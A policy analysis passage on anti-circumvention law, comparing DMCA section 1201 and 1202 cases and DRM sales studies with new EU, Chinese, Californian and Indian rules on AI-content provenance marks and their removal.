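Two recent rulings differ on SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated searches. Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells data scraped from search results, and a California judge dismissed the claims in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* explains that Google hadn't plausibly alleged that it ran SearchGuard with the copyright owners' authority. The order, which Techdirt's *dmca 1201* quotes at length, adds that some search results contain no copyrighted material and that section 1201 doesn't protect those.

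Reddit did better against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Reddit described agreements with Google that required protection for its content, which supplied the authority missing from Google's own case. The court also rejected the argument that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person may read, comparing the system to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else. One claim failed because SearchGuard limits who reaches the content but not what they do with it afterwards, so it isn't a copy control.

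The court found it plausible that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence from Reddit. This is the most concrete form of the licensing argument for section 1201, and the case could eventually produce evidence for it.

These cases are about data going into AI models. Section 1201 would probably protect the models' outputs much less. It covers only copyrighted works, which generally excludes text written by a chatbot. Collecting a chatbot's answers through a fraudulent account may not be circumvention either. Saylor cites an earlier case in which a company entered a website with a password issued to someone else. The court found no circumvention because the company had used the password system in the normal way, though without permission.

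### Missing authors' names and licence terms

Authors have also sued AI companies under section 1202, mainly alleging that developers stripped names and licence terms from works before training on them. Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024) describes a suit by news publishers against OpenAI that made only this claim. The judge dismissed it in November 2024 because the publishers hadn't shown a concrete injury. A similar claim by Ziff Davis survived a motion to dismiss a year later.

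A case about GitHub's coding assistant Copilot bears more directly on conversion. Programmers complained that Copilot reproduced their code without its licence notices. The trial judge dismissed their section 1202 claims because they hadn't shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit also ruled against them. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) of EFF welcomes the decision as a refusal to stretch a narrow provision. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief in the case, credits the decision with saving AI training. Under the trial judge's approach, a model might violate section 1202 by reproducing a work word for word without its notice, but not by paraphrasing it.

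## Sales and piracy data on copy protection

Sales data are more direct evidence than court cases of whether people buy more music, films or games when copying is harder. Court cases only show which companies had to stop selling copying tools. The best studies use periods when some products had working protection and similar ones didn't, and their results seem to conflict. Obscure albums sold better after a record company removed DRM, while PC games sold worse after hackers broke their DRM.

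### Albums with and without DRM

In April 2007, EMI became the first of the four major record companies to remove DRM from its whole catalogue of downloads. Sony, Universal and Warner didn't finish until April 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used that two-year gap to compare 5,864 albums by 634 artists on the four labels. All the albums had come out before 2007, so no label had timed a release to suit the change. The sales figures were American and counted every ten downloaded tracks as one album.

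The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other labels' sales after April 2007 from the change in EMI's sales over the same months. If EMI's sales had risen by 15% and the others' by 5%, the estimated effect of removing DRM would be about 10%. Zhang also adjusted for each album's usual level of sales and for its current CD sales, which reflect changes in popularity.

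Removing DRM raised online sales by about 10% on average, but only albums that had sold few copies in their first three years clearly gained. The table gives the 2014 working paper's estimates, and an asterisk marks changes too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Copies sold in first three years | EMI albums, DRM removed | Same artists' albums on other labels, DRM kept |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | −8%* | +9%* |
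| 100,000 to 1 million | −1%* | −19% |
| Under 100,000 | +24% | +19% |
| Under 25,000 | +30% | +24% |

The later journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* puts the gain for low-selling albums at 40%. It still finds a 10% gain overall and no benefit for top sellers.

Zhang's explanation is that people can easily share an unlocked song with a friend, who may then discover the artist and buy more of their music. This helps hits less because most people already know them. The main evidence is in the last column of the table. Some EMI artists, such as Al Green, had also recorded for other companies, and their obscure albums on those labels sold better too, even though they still had DRM. The greater convenience of DRM-free music can't explain that increase. But an unrelated rise in interest in these artists would produce the same increase, and discovery doesn't explain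 why sales of their moderately successful albums on other labels fell 19%.

The result for hits is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 32% to a gain of about 23%, so DRM may have been protecting the biggest albums. The uncertainty matters because albums that had sold over a million copies accounted for more than 69% of all sales in the sample. Zhang estimates that dropping DRM earned EMI over $8 million, but that figure excludes albums that sold more than 500,000 copies.

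The comparison also has two sources of bias. From autumn 2007, the other labels sold part of their catalogues without DRM on Amazon, which would make the measured effect too small. EMI's unlocked files on iTunes sounded better than the locked ones, which would make the effect too large.

Zhang had no piracy data, so copying may have risen along with sales. But DRM on downloads probably prevented little copying, because the same songs were available on unencrypted CDs. EMI's former head of digital operations told Zhang that no form of DRM had ever protected against flagrant piracy, and that it made music cumbersome for customers to use.

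### What a lock does to demand

Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010), in *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right*, studied that inconvenience by surveying students at a large public university, 816 in spring 2007 and 1,312 in autumn 2008. Their model measures piracy by what people are willing to pay and estimates how many are "hardcore pirates". In the model, DRM was a product feature that students disliked. Removing it raised what they would pay for legal downloads and turned some pirates into customers. Lower prices could also have benefited buyers and sellers.

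These are survey answers rather than purchases, and a student who says they would pay for an unlocked song may still download it free. Students also differ from other listeners, although many people who copied music were students. The study is useful mainly as evidence that some people had copied music partly to avoid DRM, an explanation that can't be tested with Zhang's sales figures.

*Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model of the choice between buying and copying. Piracy can fall when a company starts selling unlocked downloads, and reducing piracy doesn't necessarily raise profit. Suppose DRM stops 100 people from copying an album. If 10 of them buy it but 15 existing customers refuse the locked version, both copying and sales fall.

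### Games that hackers cracked early or late

Denuvo is software that publishers add to PC games to stop hackers from tampering with the copy protection. DRM had a better chance of working on games than on music, because a new game usually has no unprotected edition, so there is nothing useful to copy until somebody cracks it.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, analysed 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Hackers cracked some of them much sooner than others. According to heise online's *Games*, Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained the difference. If the timing is close to random, revenue from games that have not yet been cracked can be used to estimate what the cracked games would have earned without the crack.

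WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its first week earns about 20% less revenue than it would have if Denuvo had held. The loss is about 5% if the game is cracked after six weeks, and almost nothing after 12 weeks.

A later crack causes a smaller loss because most of a game's revenue comes soon after release. Protection that lasts six weeks therefore prevents about three quarters of the loss an immediate crack would cause, even if it then fails completely. For games, at least, this supports the view of DRM as a way to delay piracy.

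Volckmann concludes that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. TechSpot reports that several large publishers, including Ubisoft and EA, already remove it some months after launch.

The main weakness is that Volckmann had no sales figures. The study estimates revenue from new Steam reviews and player counts, and covers only single-player games, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains. If a crack changes how likely buyers are to write reviews, the estimate will be wrong. The evidence that the timing of cracks is random is also limited, because 86 games are too few to show whether hackers moderately prefer certain kinds of game.

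All 86 games had Denuvo, so the study measures what a publisher loses when protection fails. It doesn't compare protected games with unprotected ones, so it leaves out Denuvo's licence fee and any customers who refuse to buy a game that has it. Those customers may matter, because a study described in *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, suggested that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it.

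### Stream-ripping as licensed streaming grew

People increasingly copied music by stream-ripping. Most figures on this come from the music industry's own surveys and from MUSO, a company that tracks piracy for rights holders.

IFPI, the record industry's international federation, found that 35% of internet users ripped streams in 2017, up from 30% a year earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *Stream Ripping Piracy Goes From Bad to Worse, Music Industry Reports*. PRS for Music, a British royalty-collecting society, reported that the share using licensed audio streaming also rose over the same year, from 37% to 45%.

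By 2023, ripping had fallen to 26% in an IFPI survey of over 43,000 people, according to TorrentFreak's *Music Piracy Remains a Widespread Problem, Particularly in Emerging Countries*. The share using any unlicensed source had fallen from 40% to 29%. If those figures are right, most people who gave up ripping didn't switch to another unlicensed source. The comparison is rough, because IFPI surveyed different countries in different years and people may not admit to copying.

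In the 2023 survey, 55% of stream-rippers said they did it to avoid paying for a subscription, according to Piracy Monitor's *IFPI*. This gives some support to the RIAA's argument that ripping undercuts licensed services. But these people wouldn't necessarily subscribe if ripping became impossible, since they could still listen free with advertisements.

Traffic figures show a steeper decline. The EU's intellectual property office estimated from MUSO's data that visits to music piracy sites in the EU were 75% lower in 2023 than in 2017, despite a slight rise in the final year (Complete Music Update, *Music piracy in Europe down 75% in seven years*, 2024). *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) puts the 2023 level at 0.6 visits a month per internet user, compared with 5.1 for television. Worldwide, music piracy visits fell 18.6% in 2024, which MUSO's *What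 216 Billion Visits to Piracy Sites Reveal About Global Media* links to the growth of services such as Spotify.

Site visits don't show how much people copy, however, because one visitor may save a single song and another a hundred. Programs such as yt-dlp run on the user's computer, so a count of site visits would probably miss most of what people save with them. The choice of measure also changes how important ripping looks. In IFPI's 2023 survey, about nine in ten people who used unlicensed music ripped streams, but ripping services received 39% of the traffic to music piracy sites in 2021, according to Statista's *Music Piracy*.

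The record industry's revenue reached $31.7 billion in 2025 after eleven consecutive years of growth, by IFPI's count (Hodge, 2026, *Music matters*). IFPI's chief legal officer credits rights holders' willingness to license new services (Rechardt, 2025, *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*). Those services, including Spotify and its rivals, also brought DRM back by encrypting their streams, which listeners seldom notice. The revenue totals can't separate the effect of licensing from that of encryption.

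### Separating the law from the technology

Comparing music sales before and after section 1201 is a poor way to measure the law's effect. Its ban on circumvention tools took effect in 1998 and its ban on bypassing access controls in 2000. According to RIAA figures that Zhang cites, American music sales fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009. Few people blame the law for this decline, because file sharing spread in the same years and online shops let people buy one song instead of a whole album.

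To estimate the law's effect, a researcher needs to know what sales would have been without it. Section 1201 applied to the whole United States at once, so no state can serve as a comparison. An ideal study would observe four markets: one with both DRM and the law, one with DRM alone, one with the law alone, and one with neither. Zhang compared music with and without DRM, but American law covered all four labels in both cases. Volckmann compared working DRM with broken DRM, also without a difference in the law.

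The missing market is one with DRM but no law against breaking it, where companies could openly sell programs for doing so. Comparing its sales with those in a market that has both would show how much the law adds. Some of the benefit that Volckmann attributes to Denuvo may therefore come from the law, if fear of prosecution slows hackers or keeps cracked games off well-known sites. Zhang similarly warns that relaxing DRM might not pay in countries that enforce copyright weakly.

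Comparing sales in countries that adopted anti-circumvention laws at different times could understate the laws' effect. Germany and Britain implemented the EU's directive in 2003 and France in 2006, while Canada adopted its law in 2012. If the German law had reduced the supply of unlocked films, French viewers would have found fewer of them too, and sales might have risen in both countries.

Economists have used differences between countries to study other copyright laws. Zhang cites, for example, an event study of French music sales around a law that threatened people who repeatedly shared files illegally. That law punished copying itself, so even a clear effect on sales wouldn't show what a ban on circumvention does.

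### Sales, copying and provenance marks

The Denuvo study is the best evidence that protection helped sellers, at least for about three months, but it doesn't measure how much copying the protection prevented or displaced. Suppose a game would have sold 100,000 copies and an early crack cuts this to 80,000. If 200,000 people play the cracked version, only 20,000 of them, or one in ten, are lost customers. Had Denuvo held, the game would have sold 100,000 copies whether the other 180,000 people went without or played a cracked copy of some other game.

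IFPI's surveys come closer to measuring displacement because they cover all unlicensed sources, and they suggest that copying fell overall. But many people had also gained access to cheap licensed streaming, so the surveys don't show that closing ripping sites caused the fall.

Sales are an even worse measure of success for provenance marks than for copy protection. A publisher loses money when a game's protection fails, but an AI company loses nothing when a screenshot removes the mark from a picture, because the customer has already paid. The harm falls on a reader who mistakes the picture for a photograph. A company might even attract customers with marks that are easy to remove, since some people want to hide where their pictures came from.

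A more useful measure would be the share of views in which the mark was still readable. Like Volckmann's estimates, it would account for timing. If a fake picture gets 80% of its views in the first two days and someone strips the mark on the third, the mark was readable in at least 80% of views, even if most copies online a month later lack it. Indicator's audits measured the share of posts with a label, but calculating the share of views would require data that mostly only the platforms have.

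## Laws against removing AI marks

Most new laws on AI marks require companies to add marks but place few duties on people who remove them. Among the rules in force in the EU, China, California and India in December 2026, only China's forbid everyone from maliciously removing a mark or supplying tools to do so.

### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, explains in guidelines of July 2026 that a provider doesn't have to use a method that nobody has developed or brought to market. Feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, although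 a method's cost can count against it.

The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50(2). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Only 103 of them signed the section for providers. These include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and DeepSeek are not on the list. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the article, but they have to demonstrate this to the authorities by other means.

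The Code requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for audio, images, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, is the easiest content to paste, rewrite and translate, but it needs only the watermark because it has no file to hold metadata.

Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no mark, which exempts many social media posts and product reviews. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

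If a text scores just over the threshold, a few changes can bring it below. In the illustrative calculation of how a text watermark fades, which treats each token as a word, an unedited 200-word text scores about 7. Changing one word in ten at random lowers the score to 4.2, barely enough for strong evidence, and changing one in five lowers it to 2.3. The Code acknowledges that watermarks in free-form text may be less reliable, and lets providers restrict detectors for them to verified experts until better detectors become standard.

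By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. For example, they could build a shared detector or put a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. Someone removing marks could also read the signpost, so the Code requires that it not weaken the other watermarks.

The effects extend beyond the EU. Anthropic is watermarking Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

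### Measure 3.3 and the test results

Measure 3.3 of the Code lists conversions that a signatory's marks and detectors should together withstand "to the extent technically feasible". The list includes paraphrasing and translation cycles (into another language and back). A category called "survival of the analogue hole" covers printing and scanning, playing and re-recording sound, and filming a screen. The table compares the main items with the closest test results.

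| Conversion in Measure 3.3 | Closest test result | Achievable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Recompressing, resizing, cropping or rotating a picture | Google's engineers detected SynthID-O in over 99% of edited pictures | Yes |
| Taking a screenshot of a picture | SynthID remained readable in a widely shared hoax | Probably |
| Enhancing a voice recording | Two networks left three watermarks intact, but a denoiser removed most of the same marks in another study | Depends on the tool |
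| Replacing words | Common misspellings left SynthID-Text detectable in 93% of texts | Yes, if the edits are light |
| Paraphrasing | A moderate rewrite left SynthID-Text detectable in about 50% of texts, and a ChatGPT rewrite left every watermark tested below 30% | No |
| Translating text and translating it back | Detection was 23% for SynthID-Text and 92% for Unigram | Only with designs that have other drawbacks |
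| Printing, scanning and character recognition | Random wrong letters, like those in a poor scan, left SynthID-Text detectable in 32% of texts | Probably, if the scan is clean |
| Playing and re-recording sound | Seven of nine watermarks fell to the level of guessing | Rarely |
| Filming a screen | Google's detector found no mark in a photograph of a screen | Not shown for widely used marks |

Measure 3.3 covers some conversions that current marks easily survive and others that they usually don't. It sets neither a minimum detection rate nor a maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and they may bring in independent experts. Two providers could both claim to comply even if one detected its mark in 90% of paraphrased texts and the other in 30%.

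Anthropic, a signatory to the Code, warns in its help pages that Claude's text may have no detectable mark after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation. This limitation probably doesn't breach the Code, since nobody has shown that a text watermark can reliably survive a thorough rewrite without serious drawbacks.

It is less clear how much weight regulators should give to designs that do somewhat better than usual. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) combines SynthID-Text with a second signal based on meaning. This raised the average F1 score, which reflects both missed marks and false alarms, by 11.1% across four kinds of attack. But Huo, Qu and colleagues note in *SAMARK* (2026) that even marks based on sentence meaning are vulnerable to paraphrasing of whole paragraphs, because it changes the order of the sentences.

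The Commission's guidelines define the state of the art as accepted good practice, which doesn't have to include the latest experimental research. So a provider can probably keep using SynthID-Text while researchers publish more robust designs. The provider must adapt as accepted practice improves, but the guidelines give no date by which a promising method becomes accepted.

Measure 3.3 is weaker against deliberate attacks than its wording suggests. Signatories must assess how well marks resist copying, removal, regeneration and modification. They measure this by whether their system can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether somebody has tampered with it or made it misrepresent the content's origin. This is a sensible test for forged or copied marks, but complete removal leaves no mark to verify. A stricter rule would have been hard to justify, because *Watermarks in the Sand* proved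 that, under its assumptions, a determined user can remove any watermark.

### Conversions outside the EU's rules

Measure 3.3 covers translation into another language and back, but doesn't mention one-way translation. The Commission's guidelines widen this gap by treating AI translations of text as minor alterations that need no mark.

If one company's chatbot writes an article in English and another company's tool translates it into Spanish, the translation removes the first company's watermark. The second company has no duty to add its own. Anthropic marks Claude's translations anyway, but other providers may not.

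The exemption helps people who write their own work and use AI only to translate it, since an AI mark on a translated novel could mislead readers about who wrote it. Restricting the exemption to text written by humans would be hard, because a translation tool usually can't detect whether another company's AI wrote the original.

The guidelines also exempt format conversions and transcriptions of conversations. Image captions and short descriptions for blind readers don't need a mark, and neither does source code. But AI summaries do, as do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. So if a compliant chatbot substantially rewrites another chatbot's article, the article should gain a new mark as it loses the old one.

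### Measure 1.2 and people who never signed

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory's AI system should preserve any metadata marks already in a file that a user gives it, as far as is technically feasible. Signatories must also prohibit users and third parties from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, either in their terms or in the system's documentation. For free and open-source systems, signatories need only tell users in the documentation that they should leave the marks in place.

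These duties concern only metadata, so signatories don't have to forbid users to remove watermarks. A separate sentence, which covers both metadata and watermarks, bars signatories from supplying or advertising tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings". That rules out selling a watermark remover. It probably doesn't affect ordinary chatbots or translation tools, because they can remove text watermarks but that isn't their purpose.

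The Code acknowledges that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". A provider's terms generally bind only its own customers, and people who sell removers online have no reason to sign a voluntary code.

Section 1201 of US copyright law applies to everyone and lets copyright owners sue a company that sells circumvention tools. Neither Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act nor the Code creates a similar claim against a company that sells tools for removing AI marks. Article 50(2) requires AI providers to mark their own systems' output, even if they haven't signed the Code, but it doesn't forbid an unrelated person to remove the mark. It doesn't require platforms to preserve marks either, though the Commission encourages them to.

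The Code allows removal for good-faith, legitimate purposes, such as security audits and research, but doesn't name privacy as one of them. A journalist who strips metadata to protect a source would have to argue that doing so counts as legitimate processing.

### Rules in China, California, India and the US Congress

| Rules | Who has duties | Ban on removing marks | Ban on removal tools | Penalties | Status in December 2026 |
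|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | AI providers, with extra commitments for signatories | None for the general public | Signatories only | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Everyone, if removal is malicious | Everyone | Set by other laws | In force since September 2025 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | AI providers, and later platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers | Large platforms, from 2027 | None | $5,000 per violation per day | Partly in force |
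| India's 2026 rules | Online intermediaries, including AI services | Intermediaries must not enable removal | Intermediaries' own services only | Loss of legal immunity for users' content | In force since February 2026 |
| US COPIED Act | AI tool makers, large platforms and anyone who removes marks deceptively | Everyone, if part of an unfair or deceptive commercial practice, with a broader ban for platforms | None | Federal and state enforcement, and private lawsuits | Bill before Congress |

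China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require visible labels in many situations and hidden ones in file metadata, and encourage watermarks. Article 10 forbids any organisation or person to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to provide others with tools or services for doing so. This ban is broader than section 1201 in that it doesn't depend on copyright.

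The measures contain no separate exception for research, so researchers have to rely on their work not being judged "malicious", a term that gives officials considerable discretion. Users can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep records of the request for at least six months, which reduces the privacy of people with harmless reasons for wanting an unlabelled picture.

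California puts its main duties on companies that can mark or preserve content at scale. Since August 2026, its AI Transparency Act has required large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules called them "aligned" with California's, but the two sets of rules differ on text and on platforms' duties.

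The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for platforms. From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with over two million monthly users may not knowingly strip standardised provenance data, to the extent technically feasible. They must also look for such data and show users what they find. These duties address the routine loss of provenance data when platforms process uploads, which happens without any intent to deceive.

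The ban probably protects Content Credentials, since they use C2PA, an established standard, but it may not protect a company's proprietary watermark, which might not follow any widely adopted specification.

Another provision comes close to banning removal tools. From 2027, sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer a model that doesn't add the required disclosures. If someone deletes the marking code from an open image generator and uploads the result, the hosting site may have to remove it. Providers that license their models must require licensees to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence if they learn that a licensee has disabled it.

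The Act protects privacy by distinguishing information about the AI system from information that could be linked to a particular user. Platforms may not remove system information or digital signatures, but they may still remove a user's name or location from other parts of the metadata. The Act doesn't forbid the public to remove marks, so researchers who study removal have little need for an exception, and the Act doesn't include one.

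The penalty is fairly small for the largest companies. If a court counted one violation a day, a platform that broke the rule throughout 2027 would owe $1.825 million (365 × $5,000). The total could be far higher if each stripped file counted separately. Only public authorities can sue, so a person harmed by an unmarked fake has no claim under the Act.

California has since amended the law through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). In August, Morgan Lewis reported that the pending version would remove the threshold of one million monthly users for AI providers and drop the visible-label option. A separate proposal, the California Assembly's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), would have banned platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from files that users download. It would also have let platforms supply the data separately, in a form that people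 can't easily attach to unrelated content, which is a useful precaution against forged credentials.

India's rules cover realistic synthetic sound, pictures and video, but not ordinary text. AI services must add a visible or audible label and, where feasible, permanent metadata or another provenance mark. The services may not let users remove or suppress these labels and marks. The rules don't directly forbid an independent programmer from writing a tool to remove them, but they contain no specific exemption for researchers or for removing marks to protect privacy. Like the EU's guidelines, they exclude some translation, description and transcription if the result doesn't materially change or misrepresent the content.

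A service that breaks the Indian rules can lose its safe harbour, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A large platform could then face a separate case over each unlawful post, which could cost it much more than California's daily penalty.

Senators introduced the COPIED Act in 2024 and again in 2025. It would ban knowingly removing provenance information as part of an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Large platforms would face a broader ban, with an exception for research to improve their own security. Outside researchers wouldn't have that exception, but honest testing shouldn't count as deceptive. Someone who removed personal details for privacy could also argue that doing so wasn't deceptive. The bill would require AI tools to let users attach provenance information, but users could choose not to, so many pictures would have none for the ban to protect.

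### Why section 1202 may not cover AI marks

US law already bans removing copyright management information under section 1202, but this ban probably doesn't protect most AI marks. The statute's list of what counts as such information includes numbers and links that refer to details such as the author's name, but not the fact that an AI system made a picture. Content Credentials that name an artist might qualify, but Claude's text watermark probably doesn't, because it carries no information about the user or their organisation.

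Section 1202 also covers only removal connected with copyright infringement, so it is very hard to apply when a work has no copyright. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to be the author of the output.

Suppose someone generates a photograph of a burning embassy from a short prompt, and someone else removes its AI mark and posts the picture as news. If nobody owns the copyright, copying the picture isn't infringement. Removing the mark therefore deceives the public without helping or hiding an infringement.

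Some AI outputs can contain copyrighted material, such as a picture that copies a protected cartoon character or one that an artist has edited enough to own the copyright in the changes. Removing a mark from such a picture could help hide an infringement, but section 1202 would apply only if it covers that kind of mark.

Section 1201 of the DMCA doesn't prohibit removing a provenance mark, because the mark controls neither access nor copying. The COPIED Act would prohibit some removals by making liability depend on deception rather than copyright infringement.

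### Arguments for and against a general ban

A general ban on removing AI marks would apply even to people who never accepted an AI provider's terms. It could also give search engines, app stores and payment companies a reason to drop commercial removal tools, much as section 1201 probably kept DVD copying out of mainstream products.

Some people also have a financial motive to remove marks. In a Politico article that Uuk summarises, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI generated the content. An advertiser or influencer who expects to lose viewers may pay for a tool that removes the mark, but the threat of a fine could deter them. A legitimate company would have much more to lose than an anonymous propagandist, so a ban would probably deter commercial deception better than political fakes.

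The practical objection is that people use many removal tools, including screenshots, paraphrasers, translation software and image generators, every day for lawful purposes. A ban on every tool that can remove a mark would cover all of these, while a ban on tools designed or marketed for removal would leave them available to anyone who wanted to remove a mark. Copying software posed the same difficulty under section 1201, but a DVD copier had to break encryption, which few everyday programs do.

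A ban on the act of removing a mark would also have to distinguish deliberate removal from accidental loss, such as when an ordinary screenshot drops the mark. Requiring proof of intent would do this, but prosecutors would then have to show why a particular file lost its mark, and the file itself would contain little evidence of that.

Laws against removing AI marks also raise free speech concerns, especially in the United States. A satirist may not want an AI label to interrupt the joke, and an anonymous critic may not want to reveal which tools they used. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because its required label would have filled the screen of a parody video. Hidden marks are less intrusive, but platforms increasingly detect them and add visible labels. A ban on removing marks to deceive people would be easier to defend than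 one that made every speaker keep every mark.

Courts might treat software that removes AI marks differently from the pictures themselves. The judges in *Universal v. Corley* did so with the DVD-decryption program DeCSS, but the order they upheld protected copyrighted films. A court might give less weight to preserving information about AI origin.

People may also want to remove marks to protect their privacy. Metadata can reveal a name, a device, a place or a time. California requires hidden disclosures to identify each piece of content uniquely, so even a mark without personal details can be traceable. If the provider's records link that identifier to an account, a court order could expose an anonymous author. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting people delete everything in a mark except the statement that AI made the content.

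A broad ban could harm security research. Most of what the public knows about the robustness of AI marks comes from researchers who deliberately removed them, often with software they then published so that others could check the results. A broad ban could expose these researchers to the kind of legal threat the SDMI researchers faced. An exception that covered removing marks but not sharing test software would have the same weakness as section 1201's exemptions.

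These objections are much weaker against a duty on platforms to preserve marks. Platforms already process every upload, their conduct is easy to audit, and the duty doesn't stop researchers from testing marks or users from deleting personal details before they post. A ban on selling services marketed for deceptive removal would also be fairly narrow. A determined person could still make an unmarked fake under either measure, and probably under a broader ban too.

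China's measures already ban malicious removal of AI marks and the tools for it, so they could provide evidence on whether such bans work. Researchers would need to know how often marks disappeared before and after September 2025, and whether people who lost access to Chinese removal tools switched to foreign ones. They would also have to separate the ban's effect from that of the labelling duties that began on the same day.
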